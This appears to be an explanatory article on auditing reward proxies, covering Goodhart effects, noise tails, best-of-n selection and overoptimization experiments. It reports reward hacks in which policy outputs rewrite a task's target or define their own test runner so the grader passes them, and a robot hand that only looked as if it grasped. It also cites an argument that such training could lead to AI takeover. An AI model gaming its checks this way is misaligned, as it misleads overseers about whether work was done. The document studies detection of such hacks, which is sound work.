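# Auditing the Highest-Scoring Outputs: Where Reward Proxies Err Most and What Targeted Checks Can Show

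## The proxy, the gold label and what an audit is for

Developers improve language models by optimizing a score that a computer can produce cheaply and in bulk. The score is only a proxy for quality, so they also pay people, or run slower and stricter tests, to judge a small share of the outputs properly. Auditing means choosing which outputs to judge this way and using the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

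Suppose a company has 10,000 chatbot answers. A reward model has scored all of them, but the company's experts have time to check only 200. They could choose 200 at random, choose the 200 with the highest scores, or choose answers on which several reward models disagree, and each choice would teach them something different.

A reward model is a language model fine-tuned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It gives each answer a single number, called a proxy score. For programming tasks the proxy is often cruder, giving one if the code passes the supplied tests and zero if it fails. The gold label takes more effort to obtain, and people agree to treat it as the truth. It might be an expert's rating or the result of a fuller test suite. Auditing an output means obtaining its gold label. The gap is the proxy score minus the gold label, so a positive gap means that the proxy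 overrated the answer.

Pass-or-fail tests give the clearest examples. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a task called Countdown-Code, in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. Some responses rewrite the target in the solution file, which makes the test pass. In a second environment, built on LeetCode programming problems, some responses define their own test-running function, which the grader then executes. These outputs are hacks, meaning that the proxy accepts them and the gold label rejects them. Each hack has a gap of one, while a correct answer that passes has a gap of zero. If the tests never fail a correct answer, the average gap over a policy (the model as a source of outputs) is the share of its outputs that are hacks. The LeetCode runs started from a checkpoint where 24.2 percent of outputs were hacks, so its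 average gap was 0.242. Real tests sometimes fail correct answers, and each of these failures has a gap of minus one, so the average can be near zero even when many outputs are hacks.

Two common ways to optimize against a proxy are best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law*, even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for answers from WebGPT, a web-browsing question-answerer, and best-of-64 beat the version that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the model to make answers with high proxy scores more likely.

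### One zero and one unit

Subtracting a gold label from a proxy score makes sense only if both use the same zero and unit. Raw reward-model scores have an arbitrary offset and scale, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. A reward model learns from comparisons, and adding five points to every score changes no comparison, so a raw score of 7.3 doesn't by itself show whether an answer is good or bad.

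Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained small proxy reward models to imitate one large reward model, whose scores they treated as gold. To make the proxy and gold scores comparable, they shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxies using the gold model's probability for each preference.

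With that zero, the starting policy has no average gap by construction. Any average gap that appears later comes from optimization, and a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount looks perfect. This is harmless when picking the best of n answers, since a constant bonus never changes the winner, but it matters when reporting how good the answers are. In *RewardVerse* (2026), a study of reward models for generated video, one scoring protocol gave scores 0.77 points above the human ratings on average. The excess varied by dimension. The protocol overrated 15 of 16 dimensions, with large errors for pacing and consistency, and slightly underrated rhythm.

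### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these breakdowns into four kinds.

Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone and gets a very tall team, but probably not a very good one. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer was better, which therefore keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people wanted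 short ones. Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the system. For example, a planner who relies on a wind-speed model may build so many windmills in one place that they slow the wind. Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with goals of its own. In a story from colonial India that may be legend, British officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Most of the advice to audit top scores is based on regressional Goodhart, which is what "Goodhart" alone means from here on. In its simplest form, the proxy score equals the gold label plus random noise that averages zero, so the average gap (proxy minus gold) over all outputs is also zero. But an answer reaches the very top partly by being good and partly through favourable noise, so the average gap among the highest scorers, called the gap at the top, is positive. Its size depends on how much quality and noise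 each vary. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Reward hacks don't fit the regressional picture well. The Countdown-Code trick is closer to the cobra example, because the output tampers with its own measurement. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but the model that rewrites its target in Li and colleagues' experiments has only 3 billion parameters. It need not have planned this, since training reinforces the trick once the policy stumbles on it. Simply ranking outputs by score can't single out such hacks, because every answer that passes the tests gets the same top score, honest or not, so auditing the highest scorers only means auditing some of the passes.

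### Three uses of an audit

Training logs alone cannot replace audits when the proxy is a pass-or-fail verifier. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that the logs cannot show whether the verifier accepts wrong answers. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training proceeds identically and produces the same logs. No monitor that uses only the logs can distinguish the two worlds, however much data it collects. The proof covers only monitors with no other source of knowledge about correctness. An engineer who reads a response and notices that it defines its own grader has such knowledge, and has in effect carried out an audit.

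How the company should design the 200 checks depends on which of three quite different things it wants from them.

A team may want to estimate the average gap between the proxy and the gold label, either to tell a customer how far to trust the scores or to compare two reward models. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 answers are hacks. A uniform audit of 200 answers, in which every answer has the same chance of selection, will find two hacks on average and has a 13 percent chance of finding none. The estimated hack rate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated audits would be the true one percent.

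The purpose of an audit may be to find hacks, in order to repair the tests or learn what the tricks look like. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are hacks and that half of them are among the 500 highest scores. Checking 200 of those 500 answers at random finds about 20 hacks, compared with about two if the 200 are drawn from all 10,000. But the hack rate in the top-500 sample is ten percent, which is ten times the rate among all the answers. Weighting each result to account for its answer's chance of selection can't correct this, because the 9,500 answers outside the top 500, which include the other 50 hacks, had no chance of being selected. The raw count of hacks is also not the best measure for this purpose, because the twentieth copy of one trick adds little to the first. A search for new kinds of hack might do better to spread its checks across unlike answers.

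Or it may want to correct the policy during training by lowering the reward of each hack that an audit catches. The value of a check then depends on how strongly the next update would otherwise have reinforced that hack. Li and colleagues study a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to its group. A hack gains most when few other answers in its group pass, so they audit the groups with the fewest passes first. Sakib and colleagues, working earlier on the same kind of signal, had good reason to favor groups with more passes, because they wanted a low-variance estimate rather than a better-behaved model.

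Unlike the other uses, training also requires deciding what reward a caught hack should get. Li and colleagues show that, in the simplest version of the method, the audit design affects the expected update only through each hack's chance of being selected and the size of the correction to its reward.

### Uniform over what?

A uniform audit gives every output the same chance of being checked, but the auditor must first define the set of outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the reward model learns from pairs of answers from the starting policy and reinforcement learning then trains a different policy against it. The 10,000 answers might come from either policy.

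Best-of-n shows how much the starting and optimized policies' answers can differ, because the difference can be calculated exactly. Under best-of-64 (and assuming no ties), half of the winning answers come from the top 1.1 percent of the starting policy's scores for their prompt. An answer at the very top becomes 64 times as likely as before, while one at the 90th percentile becomes about a twelfth as likely. If the experts check 200 answers drawn uniformly from the starting policy, about two will come from that top 1.1 percent, compared with about 100 if they draw uniformly from the winners. A uniform audit of the optimized policy therefore amounts to a top-score audit of the starting one, so a comparison between "uniform" and "targeted" checks means little unless it says which policy's answers were sampled.

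Reinforcement learning can go further and produce answers that the starting policy would almost never write. Even a targeted sample from the starting policy contains too few of these answers to judge them, so the auditor has to sample from the current policy, and sample again as it changes.

The gap between the proxy and the gold label does not always widen as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward was a judge model's calibrated probability that an answer was correct, and an answer key showed whether each of the 25,600 samples in each run was correct. The gap stayed flat, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. This result comes from one small model (Qwen3-1.7B) on questions with checkable answers, and establishing it required labels on the policy's own samples.

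A related result suggests that current samples matter for correction as well as for measurement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) studies training that uses a policy's most frequent answer as the label. Stale votes were right on 33 percent of prompts and current votes on 35 percent, but stale votes delivered only 63 percent of the useful part of the update, compared with 98 percent for current votes. Majority votes are not audits, so the result applies to gold labels only by analogy.

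### Whether frequent correction is enough

The choice of population bears on a larger dispute about whether a flawed proxy must lead a powerful optimizer badly astray. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, where limited resources force trade-offs among them and the proxy covers only some. In its example, the designers of a content recommender care about revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being but include only the first two in the objective. Optimizing the proxy raises value for a while, then lowers it as the optimizer diverts resources from the omitted attributes. Under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually causes an arbitrarily large loss.

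Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that value rises with every step if a person regularly inspects the current state and revises the proxy to include the attributes that matter most there. The proof assumes that the optimizer wastes nothing and does not move far between revisions. The guarantee holds only near the state the person last inspected.

Gold labels on a policy's outputs are the counterpart of those visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a loop in which people judge the current policy's outputs and the reward model retrains on everything collected so far. Gao and colleagues calculate that if a developer covered the same total distance from the starting policy in k stages, retraining the reward model at each, the final gold score would improve in proportion to the logarithm of k, while the regressional part of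 the loss would stay the same. They derived this from their fitted curves, assuming the coefficients stay constant from stage to stage, and did not run the experiment.

A few gold labels, renewed often, might keep a proxy from diverging badly, but only if they come from the outputs where the proxy is failing. If developers check the starting policy's typical answers instead, they would be correcting the proxy for a policy that training has already changed.

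Ajeya Cotra doubts that this kind of correction is enough. In Cold Takes' *Appendices*, a companion to her 2022 essay on AI takeover, she expects that training ever more powerful systems on human feedback and automated rewards would eventually lead to a takeover, even if developers test for unintended behaviour and modify the training to remove it. The disagreement is partly about which outputs get checked, which better audit design can improve, and partly about the gold label itself, which no choice of sample can fix. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. The people judging it approved, so auditing every attempt with the same judges would have found no gap between the proxy and the gold label.

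## Theory: how the gap depends on the proxy score

The company should use its 200 checks on the highest-scoring answers only if the proxy errs more there than elsewhere. The simplest case is the regressional one, with the added assumption that the noise is independent of the gold label, so errors have the same distribution for good and bad answers. Noise here includes anything that makes a reward model misjudge an answer, such as an unintended bonus for bullet points.

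### Normal noise

Suppose that gold labels and noise both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, and take all the answers with a proxy score of s. Gao and colleagues show that their average gold label is a fixed fraction of s:

expected gold = s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. The formula holds because, for two jointly normal variables, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known variable. Here the covariance of gold and proxy is Var(gold), because the noise is independent of gold. The variance of the proxy is Var(gold) + Var(noise). The gap is the score minus the expected gold value, so it equals s × Var(noise) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) and grows in proportion to the score.

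Suppose both variances are 1. Proxy scores then have a standard deviation of 1.41, and their 99th percentile is 3.29. Among answers with that score, the gold label and the gap both average 1.65. Over the whole top 1 percent, the mean gap is 1.88. The proxy underrates the bottom 1 percent by the same amount on average, and the mean gap over all answers is zero. A uniform audit of 200 answers would correctly estimate this overall mean as zero, give or take 0.07.

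Gold labels also vary among answers with the same score. In this example, their standard deviation around the expected value is 0.71 at every score, which matters later for deciding how many checks to allocate to each part of the range. An answer scoring at the 99th percentile therefore has a 99 percent chance of having a gold label below its score, but the size of the gap is hard to predict.

Gao and colleagues give an example of how widely gold scores can scatter on a single prompt, a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of minus 0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The proxy score rose each time, while the gold score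 fell and then rose. A clean trend appears only in averages over many prompts.

In the normal model, expected gold keeps rising with the proxy score. Best-of-64 would return an answer with a proxy score of about 3.3 and a gold label of about 1.7 on average, so the true improvement would be half as large as the proxy score suggests, but still large. A big gap at the top is a reason to distrust the scores, but not to stop selecting on them.

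So regressional Goodhart alone, with normal noise, does not predict a collapse. Gao and colleagues concluded that it could not by itself explain their own experiments, where gold scores rose and then fell as optimization went on. Either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another Goodhart effect was at work. They expected that extremal Goodhart was the main cause.

### How quickly good answers run out

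The gap between proxy score and true quality arises at the top because better answers are rarer. Among answers with a given high score, those that the proxy slightly overrated by chance outnumber those it slightly underrated. The size of this imbalance depends on how steeply the number of answers falls as quality rises.

The appendix to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* shows that, when the noise is small, the gap at score s is approximately Var(noise) times the rate at which the logarithm of the gold density (how common each gold label is) falls at s. For a normal density, this rate increases with s, which is why the gap kept growing in the example.

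Suppose the gold labels have an exponential tail, so that each extra unit of quality makes answers rarer by the same factor. The logarithm of the density then falls at a constant rate of one divided by the tail scale (the distance over which the density drops by a factor of about 2.7). The gap levels off at Var(noise) divided by the tail scale. When the noise is normal, this holds for any noise variance once the score is high enough. If the noise variance and the tail scale are both 1, the proxy overrates answers scoring 10 and answers scoring 50 by the same average of one point. The gap is still larger at the top than in the middle, but an auditor gains nothing by moving from the top 1 percent to the top hundredth of a percent.

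Bounded noise also caps the gap. If the proxy never errs by more than two points, its average error can't exceed two points either. A developer can impose such a cap by clipping the scores or squeezing them into a fixed range, but that creates a new error wherever the true stakes are large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trades stocks. Profits are occasionally extreme, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

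### Heavy-tailed noise

The most damaging kind of independent noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Income and financial returns are roughly heavy-tailed. When two normal quantities add up to an extreme total, both have usually contributed, but when at least one is heavy-tailed, the total is usually extreme because of a single enormous value.

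Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, study selection by proxy score when the gold label and the noise are independent. They assume that the noise is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and that the tail of the gold labels is thinner than the tail of the noise by more than a linear factor. Under these assumptions, as the threshold score rises, the average gold label of the outputs above it approaches the average over all outputs, so almost all of an extreme score is error.

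The proof relies on how flat a heavy tail is. To clear a threshold of 1,000, an answer with a gold label of 2 needs noise of at least 998, and an answer with a gold label of zero needs at least 1,000. Under heavy-tailed noise these are almost equally likely, so clearing the threshold is almost no evidence of quality. Kwa and Thomas also prove that if the noise has a tail thinner than any exponential and gold labels have no upper limit, the average gold label above the threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. The normal case of Gao and colleagues is one example.

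El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

Heavy tails also defeat a common safeguard. Developers who train by reinforcement learning usually penalize the policy for drifting from its starting point, and they measure the drift by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies produce outputs with identical probabilities. Kwa and colleagues show that with heavy-tailed error a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score at almost no KL divergence. Such a policy can be built by raising the total probability of all outputs that score above a very high threshold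 t to c/t, for a constant c. Each of these outputs scores at least t, so together they add about c to the average score. Average quality hardly changes, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows, because extreme scores were not all that rare under the heavy-tailed distribution to begin with.

Such a policy is hard to audit with a uniform sample. When c = 1 and t = 1,000, one answer in a thousand has an error of about 1,000 points, and the average gap is about one point. A uniform audit of 200 answers would include no bad answers 82 percent of the time. Sorting all the policy's answers by score would put the bad ones first.

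Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether their errors are heavy-tailed. They scored 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked close to normally distributed. An automated search for strings with misleadingly high scores found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the string was so improbable that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, far more than that of best-of-60,000 sampling, for an average gain of about 0.02 points. A model with a finite input length can't strictly have a heavy tail, because its scores have a maximum, so what matters in practice is how the scores behave over the range an optimizer can reach.

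This is mildly reassuring about two reward models of that period. It is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers measured the tail of the score and the theorems concern the tail of the error. They think a thin-tailed score strongly suggests a thin-tailed error. But a proxy can fail badly at its highest scores even when every distribution is normal.

### When quality has a ceiling

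Many gold labels have a maximum, such as a pass on the fuller test suite or a top expert rating of five or ten. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyse this case and find that, if the noise is independent of quality, the tail of the noise alone determines what we can infer from an extreme score.

The argument compares two explanations of the same high score: a good answer with a large error, or a bad answer with a slightly larger one. With normal noise, each additional unit of error lowers the probability density by a larger factor than the last, so at extreme scores only the best answers remain plausible. With Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially on each side of zero, each additional unit lowers the density by the same factor, and the share of good answers levels off. With heavy-tailed noise, this factor approaches one as the error grows, and the share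 of good answers falls back to their share among all answers.

The table below gives the percentage of answers at each proxy score that are correct. The gold label is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and half of all answers are correct. The noise has a scale of one, except in the last row, where wrong answers have normal noise with a standard deviation of two.

| Noise | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 4 | Score 10 |
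|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62 | 82 | 97 | over 99.9 |
| Laplace | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Heavy-tailed (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 64 | 75 | 71 | 60 |
| Normal, twice as wide for wrong answers | 69 | 67 | 14 | under 0.1 |

At a score of 10 the gap is at least 9 in every row, because no gold label exceeds 1. The gap is therefore large whether selection works almost perfectly or returns almost only wrong answers. To tell these cases apart, auditors also need to report the gold labels of the highest-scoring outputs and compare them with those of ordinary outputs.

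### Errors that depend on quality

The last row of the table drops the assumption of independence, and the result is far worse than under heavy tails. The proxy in that row is passable by ordinary standards, ranking a correct answer above a wrong one in 67 percent of pairs. Yet only about 6 percent of the answers that score above 4, the top 1.2 percent, are correct. Scores vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, so most of the extreme scores belong to wrong answers.

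Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise is normal and its spread depends on quality, the most extreme scores come from whichever quality level has the widest spread, whether that level is good or bad. This is because the spread affects the log-likelihood of each quality level in proportion to the square of the score, while quality affects it only in proportion to the score. In one of their simulations, where worse outputs had noisier scores, best-of-512 did worse than random selection. The proxy's ranking accuracy was still 0.828 in one of the failing cases.

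Real errors plausibly behave like this. A reward model may have seen thousands of ordinary competent answers and very few strange ones, so its scores for the strange ones will be more erratic, and strange answers are more often bad. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice" and warn that the obvious ways of relaxing the assumption make their reassuring theorem false.

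In their counterexample, the proxy becomes more accurate but the outcome gets worse. Gold labels follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. If the proxy adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of two to every answer, the formula of Gao and colleagues applies, and an answer scoring 20 has an expected gold label of 4. The counterexample then removes the noise from every answer whose gold label is more than one standard deviation from the average in either direction. The proxy is still unbiased at each level of quality, and it is more accurate than before. But noise can no longer raise the scores of excellent answers, so nearly all the extreme scores belong to mediocre answers with large positive noise, and the expected gold label never exceeds one, however high the score.

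(Kwa and colleagues state that it falls to zero in the limit. Working through the tails gives one instead, since the better of the mediocre answers still need slightly less luck to reach a given score. Their point survives, because selection still stalls where independent noise would have let it improve forever.)

Kwa and Thomas prove that when gold and noise are independent, selecting on the proxy is never worse on average than picking at random. For any fixed value of the noise, requiring a high proxy score means requiring a gold label above some cutoff, which can only raise the average gold label. Because this is true for every value of the noise, it is also true of the selected outputs as a whole. Without independence the guarantee disappears, even if the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality. They construct a case in which very bad outputs receive enormous noise, upwards or downwards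 with equal odds, and the worse the output, the larger the noise. The bad outputs with downward noise fall to the bottom of the ranking, while those with upward noise fill the top.

Therefore, if gold labels on selected outputs average below those of the starting policy by more than chance would explain, the proxy's errors depend on quality in some harmful way. Independent noise, however heavy its tail, can bring selected outputs down to the starting average but not below it.

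Researchers still disagree about how much dependence matters. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, report that when both the goal and the discrepancy have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect. They also give an example of overoptimization with a heavy-tailed discrepancy. For the average quality of selected outputs, the light-tailed result can't extend to every form of dependence, because the counterexample above and the last row of the table both have light tails throughout. The kind of dependence, particularly whether the noisiest scores go to bad outputs, seems to matter more than its presence.

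Explanations of why gold scores eventually fell in the 2022 experiments differ in the same way. Kwa and colleagues reason that error and quality must depend on each other, because the reward models they examined have light tails and light-tailed independent error would not produce a fall. A policy optimized for high scores may produce more of the features that the reward model overvalues and people dislike. They allow that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors. The dependence explanation is compatible with the extremal one that Gao and colleagues preferred, since a reward model that fails on unfamiliar answers has errors that depend on the answer, but neither group isolated the cause.

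### A large error on a common answer

In all the models so far, the worst errors fall in a thin upper tail. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a small example in which this is true of one proxy but not another. The policy has only five possible outputs, and every score lies between zero and one.

| Output | Starting probability | Gold label | Proxy A | Proxy B |
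|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The starting policy has an average gold label of 0.3085. Proxy A overrates the rare outputs d and e, but its average gap over the starting policy is −0.008, so a uniform audit would suggest that it slightly underrates outputs on average. Best-of-n under proxy A raises the average gold label to a peak of 0.680 at n = 8. The average then falls to 0.354 at n = 64 and approaches 0.100 as n grows and selection increasingly picks output e.

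Proxy B has one serious error, on output a, which is worthless and makes up half of the policy's outputs before selection. Best-of-2 lowers the average gold label to 0.179, and more draws lower it further.

An auditor can find proxy B's error without searching a rare tail, because half of all uniform checks land on output a. The average gap over the starting policy is 0.44, which a handful of checks would reveal. A top-score audit would also find the error, since a has the highest score, but no more reliably than a few random draws. The gap also doesn't rise smoothly with the score. The second-highest-scoring output, c, is the best of the five, and the proxy slightly underrates it. There is a strong case for concentrating checks at the top with proxy A, but doing so makes little difference with proxy B, and nobody knows in advance which kind of proxy they have.

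Wahi uses a second example to show that the distance a policy has moved does not determine the harm it can do. Three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but the proxy gives the second output one point. A policy that moves most of its probability to the first output has a KL divergence of 0.280 from the starting policy and a smaller average gap. Another policy moves a little probability to the overrated second output. Its KL divergence is only 0.013, but its average gap rises from 0.33 to 0.40. An optimizer may consider either policy, and the one nearer the start exploits the proxy's error.

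KL divergence does limit the change in the average gap when the errors are bounded. If they all lie within a range of width M, the change is at most M times the square root of half the divergence. For best-of-2, this is 0.31 M. For best-of-64, the formula gives 1.26 M, which is no restriction, because an average of errors in that range can't move by more than M anyway. When the errors are unbounded, as in the heavy-tailed construction above, M is infinite and the formula gives no limit, however small the divergence.

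### Where best-of-n finds its winners

Gui and colleagues connect these models to a given amount of selection with an identity that was already standard in the study of best-of-n. Rank the starting policy's possible answers to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. All n draws fall below position u with probability u to the power n. The position of the winner therefore has the density

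n × u^(n−1)

which is nearly zero over most of the range and rises steeply close to 1. If Q(u) is the average gold label of answers at position u, then the expected gold label of the winner is the average of Q(u) under this density.

Raising the proxy scores to a power or stretching their top end doesn't change their ranks, so it doesn't affect best-of-n. An audit of best-of-n therefore needs only the order of the proxy scores and some gold labels, and the proxy and gold scores don't have to share a zero and unit.

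The curve also determines whether additional draws can do harm. One more draw matters only if it beats the current best, and the authors show that its effect depends mainly on the slope of Q near position n/(n+1), which is about the 98.5th percentile for the 65th draw. If Q rises all the way to the top, more draws never hurt on average. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, expected gold does the same as n grows, and the developer can stop at the first n where another draw fails to help.

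Detecting a downturn in Q requires gold labels near the top. For a yes-or-no gold label, the share of correct answers at a position depends on how the scores of correct and wrong answers are distributed relative to each other. A histogram of all the scores isn't enough to determine this, because many different mixtures produce the same histogram. For the same reason, the thin-tailed scores of Starling 7B-alpha can't rule out a downturn at the top. Among learned reward models scoring public pools of real answers, Gui and colleagues found downturns only rarely, and only in code generation.

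For n = 64, the density puts about 47 percent of winners (1 − 0.99^64), the answers the company would ship, above the 99th percentile. Checking 200 uniformly sampled answers from the starting policy would cover only about two in that region. In the normal example from earlier, two gold labels would estimate the region's mean gap of 1.88 with a standard error of about 0.5, which is enough to suspect a problem but far from enough to measure it. With yes-or-no labels, two checks can show only whether none, one or both of the answers were correct.

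### Faults too rare to see

The same density implies that a fault at the very top has little effect on best-of-n results until n is large enough for draws to land there often. Suppose two proxies have identical Q curves except in the top fraction δ of positions. Gui and colleagues prove that their best-of-n results differ by at most the range of the gold label times 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is the probability that at least one of the n draws falls in that top fraction. This probability is roughly nδ when n is much smaller than 1/δ, and the fault has its full effect only when n is near 1/δ or larger.

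For a fault in the top thousandth, the multiplier is 1 percent at n = 10, 6 percent at n = 64 and 63 percent at n = 1,000. A developer who tested the proxy at best-of-10 and saw steady improvement would have learned almost nothing about how it performs at best-of-1,000. Gui and colleagues show more generally that measuring a curve up to some n cannot establish what happens beyond it. For any such curve, they construct another that matches it as closely as desired up to that n and later falls back to its average.

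Heavy-tailed noise can be hidden in this way. If any share of the errors is heavy-tailed, however small, and the rest are normal, sufficiently extreme scores will come almost entirely from outputs with heavy-tailed errors. A smaller share only postpones the decline, and halving the share doubles the number of draws for which the decline is guaranteed to stay below any given size.

The best n is also larger when the noise has a lighter tail. For a yes-or-no label with half the answers correct, and noise from Student's t distribution, the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five (more degrees of freedom mean a lighter tail). With 30 degrees of freedom the noise is still heavy-tailed by definition, but accuracy returns to the average so slowly that it only improved in a simulation up to n = 512. Over the range that most developers use, such a proxy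 is as good as one with normal noise.

A uniform audit of m outputs from the starting policy includes at least one from the top-scoring fraction δ with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^m, which is also the probability that best-of-n returns such an output when n = m. Suppose that the top-scoring 1 in 10,000 outputs are hacks. A uniform audit of 200 outputs has a 2 percent chance of catching one. Best-of-64 returns one for about 0.6 percent of prompts, which may go unnoticed, and best-of-10,000 returns one for 63 percent. The company's 10,000 answers would contain about one such hack, and an expert who started with the highest-scoring answer would probably find it on the first check.

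## Experiments with known ground truth

Several kinds of error could make a proxy fail at its highest scores, and only experiments can show which kinds real proxies have. The cleanest experiments have a gold label for every output, so researchers can plot the gap between the proxy score and the gold label against the proxy score, instead of inferring it from a few checks. The label comes from either a large model that stands in for human judges or an answer key.

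### A large model as the judge

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as gold labels. OpenAI had built this model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

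The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and later fell. To describe the gold curve, they measured how far optimization had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.6 for best-of-32, 2.4 for best-of-1,000 and 3.2 for best-of-60,000. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold = d × (α − β × d)

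reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α reflects the initial benefit of optimizing, and β reflects the rate at which that benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting policy's level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and then falls more gently.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results accurately. The test was less demanding than the sixty-fold increase in n suggests, because d increased by only about 30 percent.

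Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, and therefore none for the gap. The proxy score did grow roughly in proportion to d. If it had been exactly proportional, the best-of-n gap would be the sum of a term proportional to d and a term equal to β × d². They attribute the first term to regressional Goodhart and the second mostly to extremal Goodhart.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up under more optimization. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger proxies barely beat chance. Policy size hardly mattered. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning widened the gap, because it raised the proxy score at a given divergence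 without measurably raising the gold score.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so the two methods looked very different when plotted against divergence. They looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between the two scores early on and reached a higher gold peak. An audit of best-of-n winners might therefore give a rough idea of what reinforcement learning against the same proxy will do, if the team matches the two methods by proxy score rather than divergence.

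### What a synthetic judge leaves out

Unlike human judgement, a synthetic gold label is cheap, exact and perfectly consistent. The experiment measures how far the proxies differ from the 6-billion-parameter gold model. It can't measure how far that model differs from the judgements of the people whose preferences it learned, or how far those people's choices differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

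They also warn that their reward models, which all used the same GPT-3 design, may be too similar for the results to carry over to human judges. If the gold model and the proxies share a weakness, such as a bias toward confident answers, both will overrate the same outputs, and the measured gap will be too small.

The gold model may also be unreliable on the answers that matter most in this experiment, those the proxy scores highest. The top-scoring answer out of 60,000 samples is unlike most of the answers the gold model was trained on, and where the two models' scores differ, a person might agree with either. The fall in gold scores is therefore good evidence that optimization makes a proxy's scores diverge from the gold model's, but weaker evidence of how much people would have disliked the answers.

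### Ranking the best answers wrongly

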